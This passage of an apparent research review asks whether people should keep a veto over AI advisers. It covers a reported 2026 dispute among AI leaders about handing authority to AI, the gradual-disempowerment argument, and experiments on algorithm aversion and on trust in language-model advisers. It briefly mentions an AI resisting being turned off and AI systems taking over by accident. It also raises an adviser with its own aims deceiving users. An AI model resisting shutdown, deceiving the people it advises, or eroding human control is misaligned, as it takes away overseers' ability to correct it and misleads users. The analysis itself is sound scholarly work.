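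One reply is that people can be wrong about values too. At a banking conference in July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he didn't know what the giant moral gaps in our current worldview were, but guaranteed that there were some, and hoped that AI could help people find them faster, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). AI may well help. But if an adviser points out an inconsistency and I change my mind because I see it, I have been persuaded without deferring to the adviser, so such help is no reason to give up the veto.

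A better reply is that advice on questions of value can be checked, in a way, against what the person later thinks of her choice. If she follows an adviser on ten hard personal decisions and is glad of all ten, the adviser has built a record. But the decisions also change her. Someone who leaves her job for the art residency may be glad a year later because a year among artists has made her care more about art. Had she stayed, she might have been equally glad of the security. Her later approval is some evidence that the advice was good, particularly if she could easily have regretted the choice, but unlike the genetic test it isn't independent of the advice.

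### Who is entitled to decide

Suppose a town is voting on two routes for a bypass, and an adviser with an excellent record predicts that residents will choose the route they will like less. Even if everyone accepted the prediction, few people would think the council had the right to cancel the vote. The residents' right to decide doesn't depend on how well they choose, so evidence that the adviser would choose better doesn't take it away.

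Raz's thesis about authority supports deferring to a more accurate adviser, but in later work he limited it to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. The botanist's diagnoses are plainly such a matter, but choosing a spouse is not, and for most people neither is choosing a government.

The most serious reply is that people can hand over decisions without losing their authority. Voters already let central banks set interest rates, partly because they expect to do it worse themselves. They could do the same with an AI system if they made the choice freely and could reverse it. On this view, legitimacy requires that people be able to take the power back, but nobody has to second-guess each decision. That seems right, so the argument from authority protects the veto less than it first appears to. But the voters' veto is only formal if nobody understands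 interest rates well enough to take over from the machine.

Keeping the decision can also lead to deaths, often of people other than those who decide. Someone who insists on driving when a machine would drive more safely puts pedestrians at risk as well as herself.

### The dispute of November 2026

These arguments became a public quarrel among AI companies on 25 November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical. They compare this with self-driving cars, saying that people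 should drive much less if statistics show the cars are safer.

Mills connected this outlook with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in a February interview that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety depend on a decision. The article also quoted him as saying that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

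Anthropic's rivals had already been speaking out against a handover to AI, without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", as Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared the question with old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions don't justify giving up self-government. He also said the reporting had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task from beginning to end. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI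 and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his examples of such tasks, which were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He thought letting AI do these was clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives, though companies might need to slow or stop some uses, such as AI developing more powerful AI without adequate human supervision. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

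Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Constantin (2026), however, reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei.

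People who expect a handover to AI don't necessarily want one. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity and adds, "It's not my preferred outcome." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation the "silent consensus" but rejects it himself. He told a Harvard audience that its adherents share an intuition that the change is inevitable, not a belief that it is good.

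Castro is probably right that the executives are closer on who should govern than they sound. Amodei's distinction is also useful. A clinical trial can show whether a cancer drug works, and patients lose no political rights if a machine designed it. But governing consists largely of tasks, and a program could complete some of them from beginning to end, such as deciding whether a defendant gets bail or setting an interest rate. A society could hand over thousands of these tasks, each for good reasons, without ever deciding to be governed by AI.

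### When each handover is right and the sum is dangerous

Altman had described this danger in his conversation at the Federal Reserve sixteen months earlier, as the third of three ways AI could go badly wrong. The first two were that someone could misuse a superintelligence before others were able to defend themselves, and that an AI could resist being turned off. In the third, nobody is malicious, and AI systems take over more or less by accident because people rely on them without understanding them. He introduced this case with the history of chess, where he said human partners soon only made the programs worse. Then he asked what would happen if AI became so capable that a US president "cannot do better than following ChatGPT-7's recommendation" but could not understand the advice. He imagined handing over the running of OpenAI in the same way.

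Following an AI's advice "might be the right decision in any individual case," Altman said, but society would have collectively moved much of its decision-making to a system it doesn't fully understand. He saw an early form of this in young people who told him they couldn't make any decision without ChatGPT. Even if its advice were far better than any human therapist's, he thought there was something bad and dangerous about everyone deciding to live by an AI's instructions.

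Altman didn't explain how many right decisions could add up to a wrong one, but it's easy to construct an example. Suppose 1,000 banks each follow advice that is wrong on one day in 100. If they use different advisers that err independently, about 10 banks go wrong on a typical day, and the other 990 can absorb the damage. If they all follow the same advice from one adviser, nothing goes wrong on 99 days, but all 1,000 banks fail together on the hundredth. Each bank faces the same 1 per cent risk in both cases, so none has a reason of its own to choose a different adviser. A bank that overrides good advice bears the loss itself, while every bank benefits from the variety.

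*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the worry from shared mistakes to the loss of human influence. It argues that governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies partly because they need workers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to care what people want, even if every law and voting right stays in place. The botanist is in the same position when her override button still works but she no longer stops any errors. Competition is enough to cause this, without any AI planning it. Altman told the conference he remembered a remark that a bank that doesn't adopt AI can't compete with a new bank built entirely around it.

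So far this has gone more slowly than many predicted. Ball said in his lecture that if believers in the silent consensus had known five or ten years ago how capable today's systems would be, they would have expected far more joblessness and human disempowerment than there is. He conceded that he could turn out to be wrong if autonomous AI companies began to beat human ones.

People can also lose power and still live well. Industrialisation cost the European aristocracy much of its relative power, yet many aristocrats were no worse off, and a great many other people gained a say in their own lives. But the people who took power from the aristocrats needed food, courts and safe streets as much as the aristocrats did. AI systems that ran an economy would need none of these for themselves, so whether they kept providing them to people would depend on the systems' aims.

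## The case that people still overrule machines too often

For decades, psychologists who studied forecasting worried that people rejected machine advice too often. The worry that people will hand power to machines one decision at a time assumes the opposite. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, trace the psychologists' concern back to Paul Meehl, who reviewed 20 studies in 1954 and found that simple formulas predicted outcomes such as grades and parole violations better than human judges did. Many experts kept relying on their own judgment, even though a later review of 136 studies put the formulas' average advantage at 10 per cent.

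On this view, a weak veto may be a smaller problem than overruling the machine too often. The botanist's laboratory sent out slightly fewer wrong reports in her fourth year, when she had almost stopped overriding the program, than in her first. If wrongly overriding the program is as harmful as wrongly accepting its answer, the laboratory had improved.

### Seeing an algorithm err

Dietvorst and colleagues illustrate algorithm aversion with a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. She will probably trust her own judgment again tomorrow, but if her GPS had made the same mistake, she might stop using it.

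In the first of five experiments, 361 participants played the part of an admissions officer. They read facts about real MBA students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each had ranked in success among classmates, as a percentile. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the results, a third did both, and a fourth had no practice round. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

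In this task, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the true results, compared with 0.16 for people's forecasts. Yet participants who had seen it forecast were much less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. Their confidence in it averaged about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1 among the others. Seeing their own, larger errors didn't significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

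Another experiment showed all 206 participants both sets of forecasts and tried three payment rules. Two more, run online with 410 and 1,036 people, asked participants to estimate how US states rank by number of airline passengers. People's errors on this task were nearly twice as large as the model's. In the last experiment, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. Seeing the model's forecasts made people less likely to choose the model in all four experiments that tested this. Across all five experiments, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and 83 per cent of them saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it.

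Unrealistic expectations may be part of the explanation. In the larger airline experiment, people with no practice round expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. They also overestimated themselves, expecting to get about 17 right when people got 2. But seeing errors consistently reduced people's confidence only in the model.

The effect was much smaller when the model's lead was larger. The correlation between having seen both forecasters and rejecting the model was 0.38 in the first admissions experiment, but 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline experiments. These figures are phi coefficients, which measure the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, calculated from the published test statistics. In the larger airline experiment, among participants who thought the model was more likely to be perfect than they were, 63 per cent of those who had not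 seen it perform chose it, compared with 55 per cent of those who had. The airline experiments also used different participants and a single paid forecast, so the model's larger lead may not fully explain the smaller effect. Still, the results fit the idea that aversion fades as the machine's superiority becomes obvious.

### A small amount of control

The same team then looked for a way to make people use imperfect models. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how 20 high school students had scored on a maths test, and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use either the model's forecasts unchanged or only their own, 32 per cent chose the model. That rose to 76 per cent when they could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73 per cent when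 they could overrule it completely for half of the students.

How much people could adjust the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47 per cent chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, 71 per cent when they could change them by 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68 per cent when they could change them by only 2. People who could make adjustments also forecast more accurately, because more of them used the model. A third experiment found that people who had been free to adjust the forecasts were more likely to believe the model was better than they were, and to choose a model again.

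Letting participants change the model's forecasts by just 2 percentiles made them rely on it much more, which is good news for anyone who thinks people overrule machines too often. It is less reassuring if the veto is supposed to stop errors. A 2-percentile change can't do much to correct a forecast that is off by 17.5 percentiles, so participants accepted the model's mistakes almost unchanged, and did so more willingly because they had some say. An override button in an office could likewise make people comfortable with advice that they then hardly ever reject.

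### The same advice under two labels

*Algorithm appreciation* is the opposite tendency, in which people give the same advice more weight when told it comes from an algorithm than when told it comes from a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) measured it in *Algorithm appreciation* using the judge-advisor design. The advice was an average of other people's estimates, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it to either an algorithm or other people.

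In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. On average, they gave advice a weight of 0.45 when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from other people. The figures were 0.37 and 0.21 for predicting how songs would place in the charts, and 0.38 and 0.26 for predicting whether one stranger would be attracted to another. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited largely through a mailing list for the study of judgment, to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, they expected people to give more weight to human advice.

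People's preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own judgment. Logg and colleagues used the airline task from the aversion experiments, without the practice round, and let 403 people choose which forecast would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88 per cent chose the algorithm, compared with 66 per cent when it was their own.

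The preference for algorithmic advice disappeared among experts. Seventy professionals in US national security and 301 members of the public estimated a man's weight and made three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The public relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from people, while the professionals largely ignored both. As a result, the professionals forecast less accurately than the public when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm. There were only three forecasts, and for one of them the advice was badly wrong, putting the chance of an event that happened at 12 per cent. But the professionals resemble the people who usually hold a veto at work more than the public does, so their result matters more here than their small number suggests.

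Even people who appreciate algorithms may rely on them too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some of 671 participants that their advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that an algorithm had based it on the estimates of 314 people. The best policy is to move about halfway towards one stranger's guess, and nearly all the way towards the combined estimate of 314 people. On average, participants moved 24% of the way towards the person's guess and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate. They gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but fell much further short of the best policy with the algorithm.

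### Why the two sets of results differ

The two teams' findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues never showed participants how accurate the advice had been, and Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who hadn't seen the model perform were usually willing to use it. People became averse to the model once they had watched it make errors.

People also overrule machines partly because they prefer their own judgment, as the fall from 88 to 66 per cent shows. They usually move only about a third of the way towards anyone's advice, so when a study sets an algorithm against the participant's own forecast, ordinary stubbornness can look like distrust of machines. Stubbornness can't be the whole explanation, because seeing the model err put people off it even when the alternative was another participant's forecast.

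Whether people favour human or AI advice also depends on the task. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave people identical advice labelled as human or AI, and told everyone that the source was 80 per cent accurate. When participants had to date a painting, 52 per cent of answers changed noticeably after AI advice and 46 per cent after human advice. For detecting sarcasm, the figures were 34 and 40 per cent. Most participants thought AI would be better at dating paintings and people better at detecting sarcasm, so they used advice more often when it came from the source they believed to be more capable. Once they had decided to use advice, the label made little difference to how they used it.

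*AI aversion or appreciation?*, a much larger review published in *Psychological Bulletin* in 2025, reached a similar conclusion. It combined more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task didn't call for attention to a particular individual; otherwise they preferred a human. A run of surprising right answers could change people's belief about capability, but the other reason for aversion might remain. A patient could accept that a program diagnoses better than her doctor and still feel that it overlooks what is unusual about her.

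Learning about an algorithm's accuracy can make people more or less willing to rely on it. *In Praise of Computation* found people about equally divided between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many shifted towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others didn't. The form of the information probably matters. An average error of 17.5 percentiles sounds poor to someone who doesn't know how large her own error would be, whereas "right in 39 of our last 40 disagreements" compares the algorithm's judgment with hers.

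### The flawless adviser that people ignored

James Schaffer, a scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, reported that two thirds of human decisions in an experiment disagreed with the AI, however many errors it made. The laboratory and the University of California, Santa Barbara, ran the experiment, which the laboratory announced under the headline *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019). The result seems to contradict the idea that people reject machines mainly because they see them err, since a machine that makes no errors should then do well.

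In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019) had 529 people play a game about three diners who split every bill equally. In each round, a player orders either a hot dog or a lobster. Lobster always gives her more points in that round, but all three diners do better if everyone orders hot dogs. The other two diners were programs that mostly copied her previous order, with some random betrayal or forgiveness, so she had to work out how they were behaving. She could move her mouse over an adviser called the Dining Guru to see which dish it recommended.

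The "flawless" version of the Guru made the best recommendation it could from what had happened so far. It chose the better dish 78 per cent of the time in simulations, compared with 59 per cent for human players. Even the version with the most deliberate errors reached 60 per cent. Players could have followed any version without doing worse on average, and would have gained a lot from following the best one. On average, they followed the advice 33 per cent of the time.

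That figure is too low to reflect disagreement alone. There were only two dishes, so someone who ordered at random would have matched the Guru about half the time. The most likely explanation is that rounds in which a player never asked for advice counted as failures to follow it. If so, many players never saw the advice they were counted as not following. They also had no reason to think it was flawless, because the researchers had warned them that the Guru might not make the best decisions and hadn't shown them its record.

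The experiment is better evidence that overconfident people don't ask for help. Players who said they knew this kind of game well followed the advice less often and played slightly worse than the others, yet they reported trusting the Guru more. A company that surveyed its staff about their trust in an AI adviser could therefore badly misjudge how much they use it. When the Guru explained its recommendations, the quarter of players who claimed the least familiarity followed about 40 per cent of them instead of 30, but the rest showed no clear change.

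### When machines become the normal choice

Aversion may also depend on what people are used to. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,199 people. In one, participants read about a college where either a human officer or an algorithm had failed to spot 16 of 30 applicants who would never graduate, then rated how serious and worrying the failure was on a six-point scale.

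When the story said that colleges normally used human officers, participants rated the algorithm's failure 5.01 on average and the officer's identical failure 4.23. When it said that algorithms had done the job for ten years and were standard practice, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60, so the gap shrank from 0.78 points to 0.31. The effect on recommendations was stronger. When algorithms were the convention, participants were more inclined to replace a human who had erred than an algorithm that had made the same errors. Participants only read a story and had nothing at stake, but the result suggests that some of the older aversion to algorithms was dislike of anything new.

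Language models trained on human writing also express the older preference for human experts over algorithms. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) asked several models, all now well behind the best, to rate their trust in each. Every model rated the humans higher, by about 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet and 31 for Llama 3 70B. But stated trust poorly predicted how the Dining Guru's players behaved, and it may predict models' behaviour no better.

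### Advisers that rarely err

The people who turned against the admissions model had seen it miss repeatedly. It would have earned an average of $1.78 over ten paid forecasts, at a dollar for each one within five percentiles, so it came that close less than a fifth of the time. Someone who watched 15 of its practice forecasts would typically have seen about 12 misses. Even when the model beat her, it forecast poorly and she did slightly worse, so she hardly ever saw anything that would count as a surprising right answer.

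An adviser that errs once in 1,000 answers gives people far fewer errors to react to. A user who checks 100 of its answers has a 90 per cent chance of finding none. Dietvorst and colleagues expected aversion to weaken in such cases. They cited Nate Silver, the statistician whose model called all 50 states correctly in the 2012 US presidential election and silenced its critics. They doubted that such cases would be common, because most outcomes are hard to predict and algorithms rarely beat people by more than they had in the experiments. That was a reasonable judgment about forecasting formulas in 2015, but Go engines beat people by a much wider margin.

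Aversion could return when such an adviser finally makes a visible mistake. But by then using it would probably be the normal way to do the job, and Tariq and colleagues found that people are more forgiving of errors made by whoever or whatever normally does a job.

The better evidence for this view comes from people who relied too little on advice without having seen any errors, such as those who gave the combined estimate of 314 people a weight of 0.34, or the players who rarely consulted the Guru. They were reluctant because they were confident in themselves, and a record free of errors wouldn't necessarily change that. But those participants had no record to go on. To test whether such confidence lasts, experiments would need to let people watch the adviser win repeated disputes with them.

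## Do surprising successes make people drop their objections?

Surprising right answers probably do weaken people's veto over AI advice, but many people defer to an AI adviser before it has any record. To measure how losing disputes affects people's confidence, researchers have to stage the disputes and then tell people who was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Cameron Jones, Benjamin Bergen and colleagues, reports four experiments on this, the closest test so far of whether surprising right answers weaken the veto.

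### Two surprising right answers

In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. The students got 49 per cent right, about the same as guessing. Each student then discussed four of the questions with an AI adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, in a chat window. The student had answered all four confidently, two correctly and two wrongly. After each conversation, which took little more than a minute on average, they answered the question again and saw the correct answer.

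Jones and colleagues told the model which answers to defend. It defended the correct answer every time for one group of students, half the time for a second, and never for a third. It agreed with each student on two questions and disagreed on two. In the first group, it therefore disagreed on exactly the two questions the student had confidently got wrong, so she saw two surprising right answers within a few minutes.

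On a fifth question, the adviser disagreed with every student and defended the false answer about half the time. Students switched to its answer 95 per cent of the time if it had always been right, 80 per cent if it had been right half the time, and 61 per cent if it had always been wrong. When the adviser with the perfect record defended a false answer, 23 of 24 students (96 per cent) switched to it, so only one effectively vetoed the wrong advice.

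But the researchers had picked a fifth question that the students were unsure about. Their average confidence in their own answer was 21 per cent, compared with 91 per cent on the first four. Students this unsure had little objection to drop, and the researchers estimated that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. The difference between the always-right and half-right advisers is also uncertain. It was statistically significant for confidence, which moved 48 points towards the always-right adviser and 30 points towards the half-right one, but not for switching (p = 0.086).

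### Objections that people felt sure of

The third experiment, with 420 students, comes much closer to testing a veto. This time the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Their confidence in that answer averaged 95 per cent. The adviser always defended the wrong answer, so everyone who switched dropped a correct objection.

The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser had been right or wrong on the first four questions, and whether students saw the correct answers. They also varied the form of the advice. Some students had a conversation, while others saw only a one-line hint that named an answer and gave no reasons. The table shows how many students switched to the false answer at the end.

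| Form of advice | Correct answers shown? | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

After students watched the adviser win two disputes, it persuaded two thirds of them to give up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Their effective veto was 33 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for students who had watched the adviser fail.

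Losing the two disputes may also have made students doubt themselves, but self-doubt alone can't explain the difference. Students whose adviser was always wrong also learned that they had made two confident mistakes, and only 21 per cent of them switched.

Bare hints help to separate deference from persuasion, because a student who switches after reading one has seen no argument and is therefore deferring. Seeing a perfect record instead of a hopeless one raised such switching from 6 to 25 per cent. The record's effect on switching was not significantly larger in conversations, which suggests that a good record and a good argument each lead some people to switch. Still, after losing two disputes to an adviser they had only seen be right, three quarters of the students rejected its false hint.

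The model also conceded to the student in about 8 per cent of conversations in the third experiment, usually when it had to defend something false. A model that conceded less often might have won over more people. The fourth experiment used GPT-5, which never conceded in 702 conversations.

The students' confidence was a poor guide to when they should keep their own answers. Across the experiments, 45 per cent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. Lackey's policy of following an authority unless one is certain it is wrong would have done badly on these questions, though the researchers deliberately chose ones that people tend to get wrong.

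Confident people were somewhat more likely to resist the model when they had been right than when they had been wrong. The researchers estimated that the model would persuade about 82 per cent of people who were 50 per cent confident, whether or not they had been right. Among people who were 90 per cent confident, it would persuade 60 per cent of those who had been right and 77 per cent of those who had been wrong. People who said they knew more about a subject were no better at resisting the model, but in the first three experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat better at resisting it.

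### Where reliance starts

Jones and colleagues expected students to distrust the adviser at first and to defer to it only after it had proved reliable. They concluded instead that trust in language models starts high and "is lost rather than gained". Their second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students who never saw the correct answers. On the last question, 90 per cent switched if the adviser had always been right, 88 per cent if it had been right half the time, and 89 per cent if it had always been wrong. Students who knew nothing about the adviser's record thus deferred almost as often as students in the first experiment who had seen it get everything right.

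An unbiased learner who starts out trusting would also react more to errors than to successes. Laplace's formula for disputes assumes that a person starts with no opinion. In a more general version, she starts with an estimate *p*₀ of how often the adviser is right and gives that estimate the weight of *S* past cases. After *c* successes and *f* failures, her new estimate is

(*S* × *p*₀ + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

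Laplace's formula is the case where *p*₀ is 1/2 and *S* is 2. Suppose she starts at 80 per cent with a weight of 10 cases. Because she expects successes, four of them raise her estimate only to 12/14, or 86 per cent, while four failures lower it to 8/14, or 57 per cent.

An adviser's successes should teach a person more when she doesn't expect them, as when she feels sure of her own answer. The third experiment fits this. Among students who had conversations with an adviser but never saw the correct answers, 38 per cent gave up their most confident answer when the adviser was always right, and 48 per cent when it was always wrong. Seeing the adviser's successes raised the first figure to 67 per cent, and seeing its failures lowered the second to 21 per cent. With about 50 students in each group, a rise of 29 points is unlikely to be chance. Trust may therefore be "lost rather than gained"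 mainly on questions where people are unsure and accept the advice from the start. But when the advice was a bare hint, seeing the successes raised switching only from 19 to 25 per cent.

The fourth experiment also tested whether reliance rises. Participants gave way to an always-right model in 90 per cent of cases on the last question, compared with 83 per cent on first questions, a difference that could be due to chance. But this comparison was biased against finding a rise, because the model usually defended the truth on first questions and did so only about half the time on the last. When the comparison included only first questions on which the model was equally likely to defend either answer, the rise was from 74 to 90 per cent and statistically significant. The rise fell just short of significance in an analysis that used all the first questions and adjusted for whether the model was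 defending the truth.

Students followed a bad adviser more readily than their opinion of it would suggest. In the first experiment, 61 per cent of those with the always-wrong adviser switched to its answer on the fifth question, but in a survey afterwards they rated their willingness to follow its advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7. They also couldn't tell whether it was mistaken or lying, rating honest mistakes at 5.7 out of 7 as an explanation and deliberate deception at 5.9. An adviser with aims of its own could therefore make several harmful recommendations before people recognised them as more than errors.

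### When nobody says who was right

The adviser's record had no effect in the second experiment, and none in the third among students who didn't see the correct answers, although these students did notice some errors. When the adviser disagreed with students on the first four questions of the second experiment, they adopted its answer 83 per cent of the time if it was right and 53 per cent if it was wrong. But students who had resisted the false arguments followed the same adviser just as readily on the fifth question. They apparently trusted themselves enough to keep an answer, but not enough to conclude that the adviser was bad.

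Outside the laboratory, people may be able to learn more than this without feedback. Lu and Yin (2021) found that people who had little feedback about a model's performance judged it by how often it agreed with them, especially on answers they felt confident about. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, note that such rules of thumb can lead people to rely on a model too much or too little. Judging by agreement could not have helped the students, because every adviser agreed with them on two of the first four questions and half of their confident answers to those four were wrong. It works better for people who are usually right when they feel confident, but it counts surprising right answers against the adviser and so can lead to more overrides. Jones and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which people did learn an adviser's quality without feedback.

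### Human advisers with the same record

In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers told both kinds of adviser which answers to defend. Everyone saw the correct answers. On the last question, the people being advised were about 90 per cent confident in their own answer, and half of them were right. GPT-5 persuaded them 90 per cent of the time if it had always been right, and 55 per cent of the time if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded them 51 and 45 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

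The researchers hadn't said whether the adviser was a person or a machine, but 94 per cent of those who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI. Those who talked to a person guessed no better than chance. Participants noticed when human advisers had been right, and they estimated similar error rates for people and models with perfect records, but they gave only the model a higher rating for reliability.

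Jones and colleagues offer two explanations. People may expect a program, more than a person, to perform as it did last time. Human advisers may also have made their success less persuasive by explaining their answers badly, since many didn't understand the correct answers they were defending. They made false statements in 35 per cent of the conversations in which they defended the correct answer, compared with about 5 per cent for GPT-5. One wrote that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity".

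The second explanation seems likely to deserve more weight here, because when an adviser gives a visibly bad reason for a right answer, people put the answer down to luck. If so, a fluent justification helps persuade people on the question at hand and also leads them to credit the adviser for being right, which makes its next piece of advice harder to reject.

### Why a confident mistake may teach the most

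The researchers chose their students' most confident mistakes because of the *hypercorrection effect*. After learning the right answer, people are more likely to correct a mistake they were confident in. In Scientific American, the psychologist Janet Metcalfe gives the example of someone who confidently names Toronto as the capital of Canada and will probably remember being told that it is Ottawa. Someone who guesses, without much confidence, that amethyst turns blue when heated will probably forget being told that it turns yellow.

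*The correction of errors committed with high confidence* (Butterfield and Metcalfe, 2006) describes the original 2001 experiment, in which participants answered general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence and saw the correct answer whenever they were wrong. In a retest (five minutes later, according to *Predicting as a learning strategy*), they corrected 61 per cent of their low-confidence errors and 87 per cent of their high-confidence errors. The researchers had expected the opposite, since a strongly held error ought to be the hardest to replace. Participants still remembered their confident errors. When they had to write down three possible answers and mark the right one, they included the old error more often if they had been confident in it.

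Familiarity explains part of the effect. People tend to make confident errors on subjects they know something about, so the right answer is often already partly familiar. But the effect shrank rather than disappeared when the researchers controlled for how easy each question was.

Surprise seems to explain another part. Butterfield and Metcalfe tested this by often having participants listen for a faint tone while the correct answer was on the screen. Participants missed more tones after confident errors, apparently because the surprising answer had taken up their attention, and they later remembered an answer better if they had missed the tone that came with it. In an earlier study that Butterfield and Metcalfe describe, a brain signal associated with novel events was larger after confident errors, and a larger signal predicted that the person would later get the question right.

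The effect is also fairly durable. *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (2010) found that delaying the feedback didn't reduce it, which matters for people like the botanist, whose genetic tests come back a week after she signs. *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, by Butler, Fazio and Marsh, still found the effect a week after the feedback, although some of the old mistakes had come back.

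This evidence shows that people remember the right answer, but not that they come to trust whoever gave it. Someone can remember that Ottawa is the capital of Canada without becoming more willing to believe the friend who told her. A link between memory and trust is plausible, because surprise may also help people remember incidental details, such as who was right. *Predicting as a learning strategy* further supports the role of surprise by citing a study that tested memory for irrelevant features of the feedback as well as for the answer.

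Some evidence also counts against a simple link between confident mistakes and self-doubt. In *Inverse Hypercorrection of Metacognitive Errors*, participants predicted which word would follow an image and rated their confidence. They adjusted their confidence more when it had been too low than when it had been too high. A person may therefore learn the answer from a confident mistake and still be nearly as sure of herself on the next question. To measure the effect of surprise, an experiment would need to compare advisers that win the same number of disputes, some on questions people feel sure about and others on questions people feel unsure about. Jones and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

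People are also easy to mislead just after a confident mistake. *Memory and truth* (Metcalfe and Eich, 2019) reports five experiments in which the feedback was sometimes false. When people had been wrong, greater confidence made them more likely to remember the feedback, whether it was true or false. Confidence had no such effect when they had been right and saw false feedback. In the first experiment, people who had been right tended to go back to their own answer on the final test, particularly if they had been confident in it.

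It therefore matters who tells people that the adviser was right. If the company that sells a diagnostic program also reports which diagnoses proved correct, a false report could be as memorable as a true one in cases where the doctor's own knowledge had fallen short.

### How people revise their opinion of an adviser

In earlier experiments cited by Jones and colleagues, people relied more on a system if they had seen it perform well (Yu and colleagues, 2016) or had been told it was accurate (Yin and colleagues, 2019). But these average effects don't show how rarely people change their minds.

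Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten questions of each kind. On each question, a participant saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was correct, and then estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. In 67 per cent of the 7,200 cases, the estimate didn't change. On average, people's estimates seemed to move about half as far as the formula with *p*₀ and *S* predicts. Among only the estimates that did change, the average movement was about 95 per cent of the predicted amount.

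A person who leaves her estimate unchanged may have changed her mind slightly and not bothered to move the slider. But people who never moved it weren't well informed from the start, since their estimates were off by about 30 percentage points on average by the end of a task, compared with 21 for everyone else.

People were more likely to change their estimates when the result was further from what they had expected, which is another reason to think that surprising successes matter more than routine ones. After allowing for the size of the surprise, people were slightly less likely to change their estimates after a success than after a failure. This may mean that failures affect people more, or only that some people had already moved the slider close to the top.

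Over a longer period, people may also stop disagreeing with the adviser in the first place. *The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies in which people estimated corporate credit ratings, received an AI's advice and could then adjust their estimates. They made 30 decisions over three sessions and got feedback on their own accuracy and the AI's. They came to rely on the advice more but never deferred to it completely, usually settling between their own estimate and the AI's. Their first estimates, made before they saw the advice, also moved closer to the AI's.

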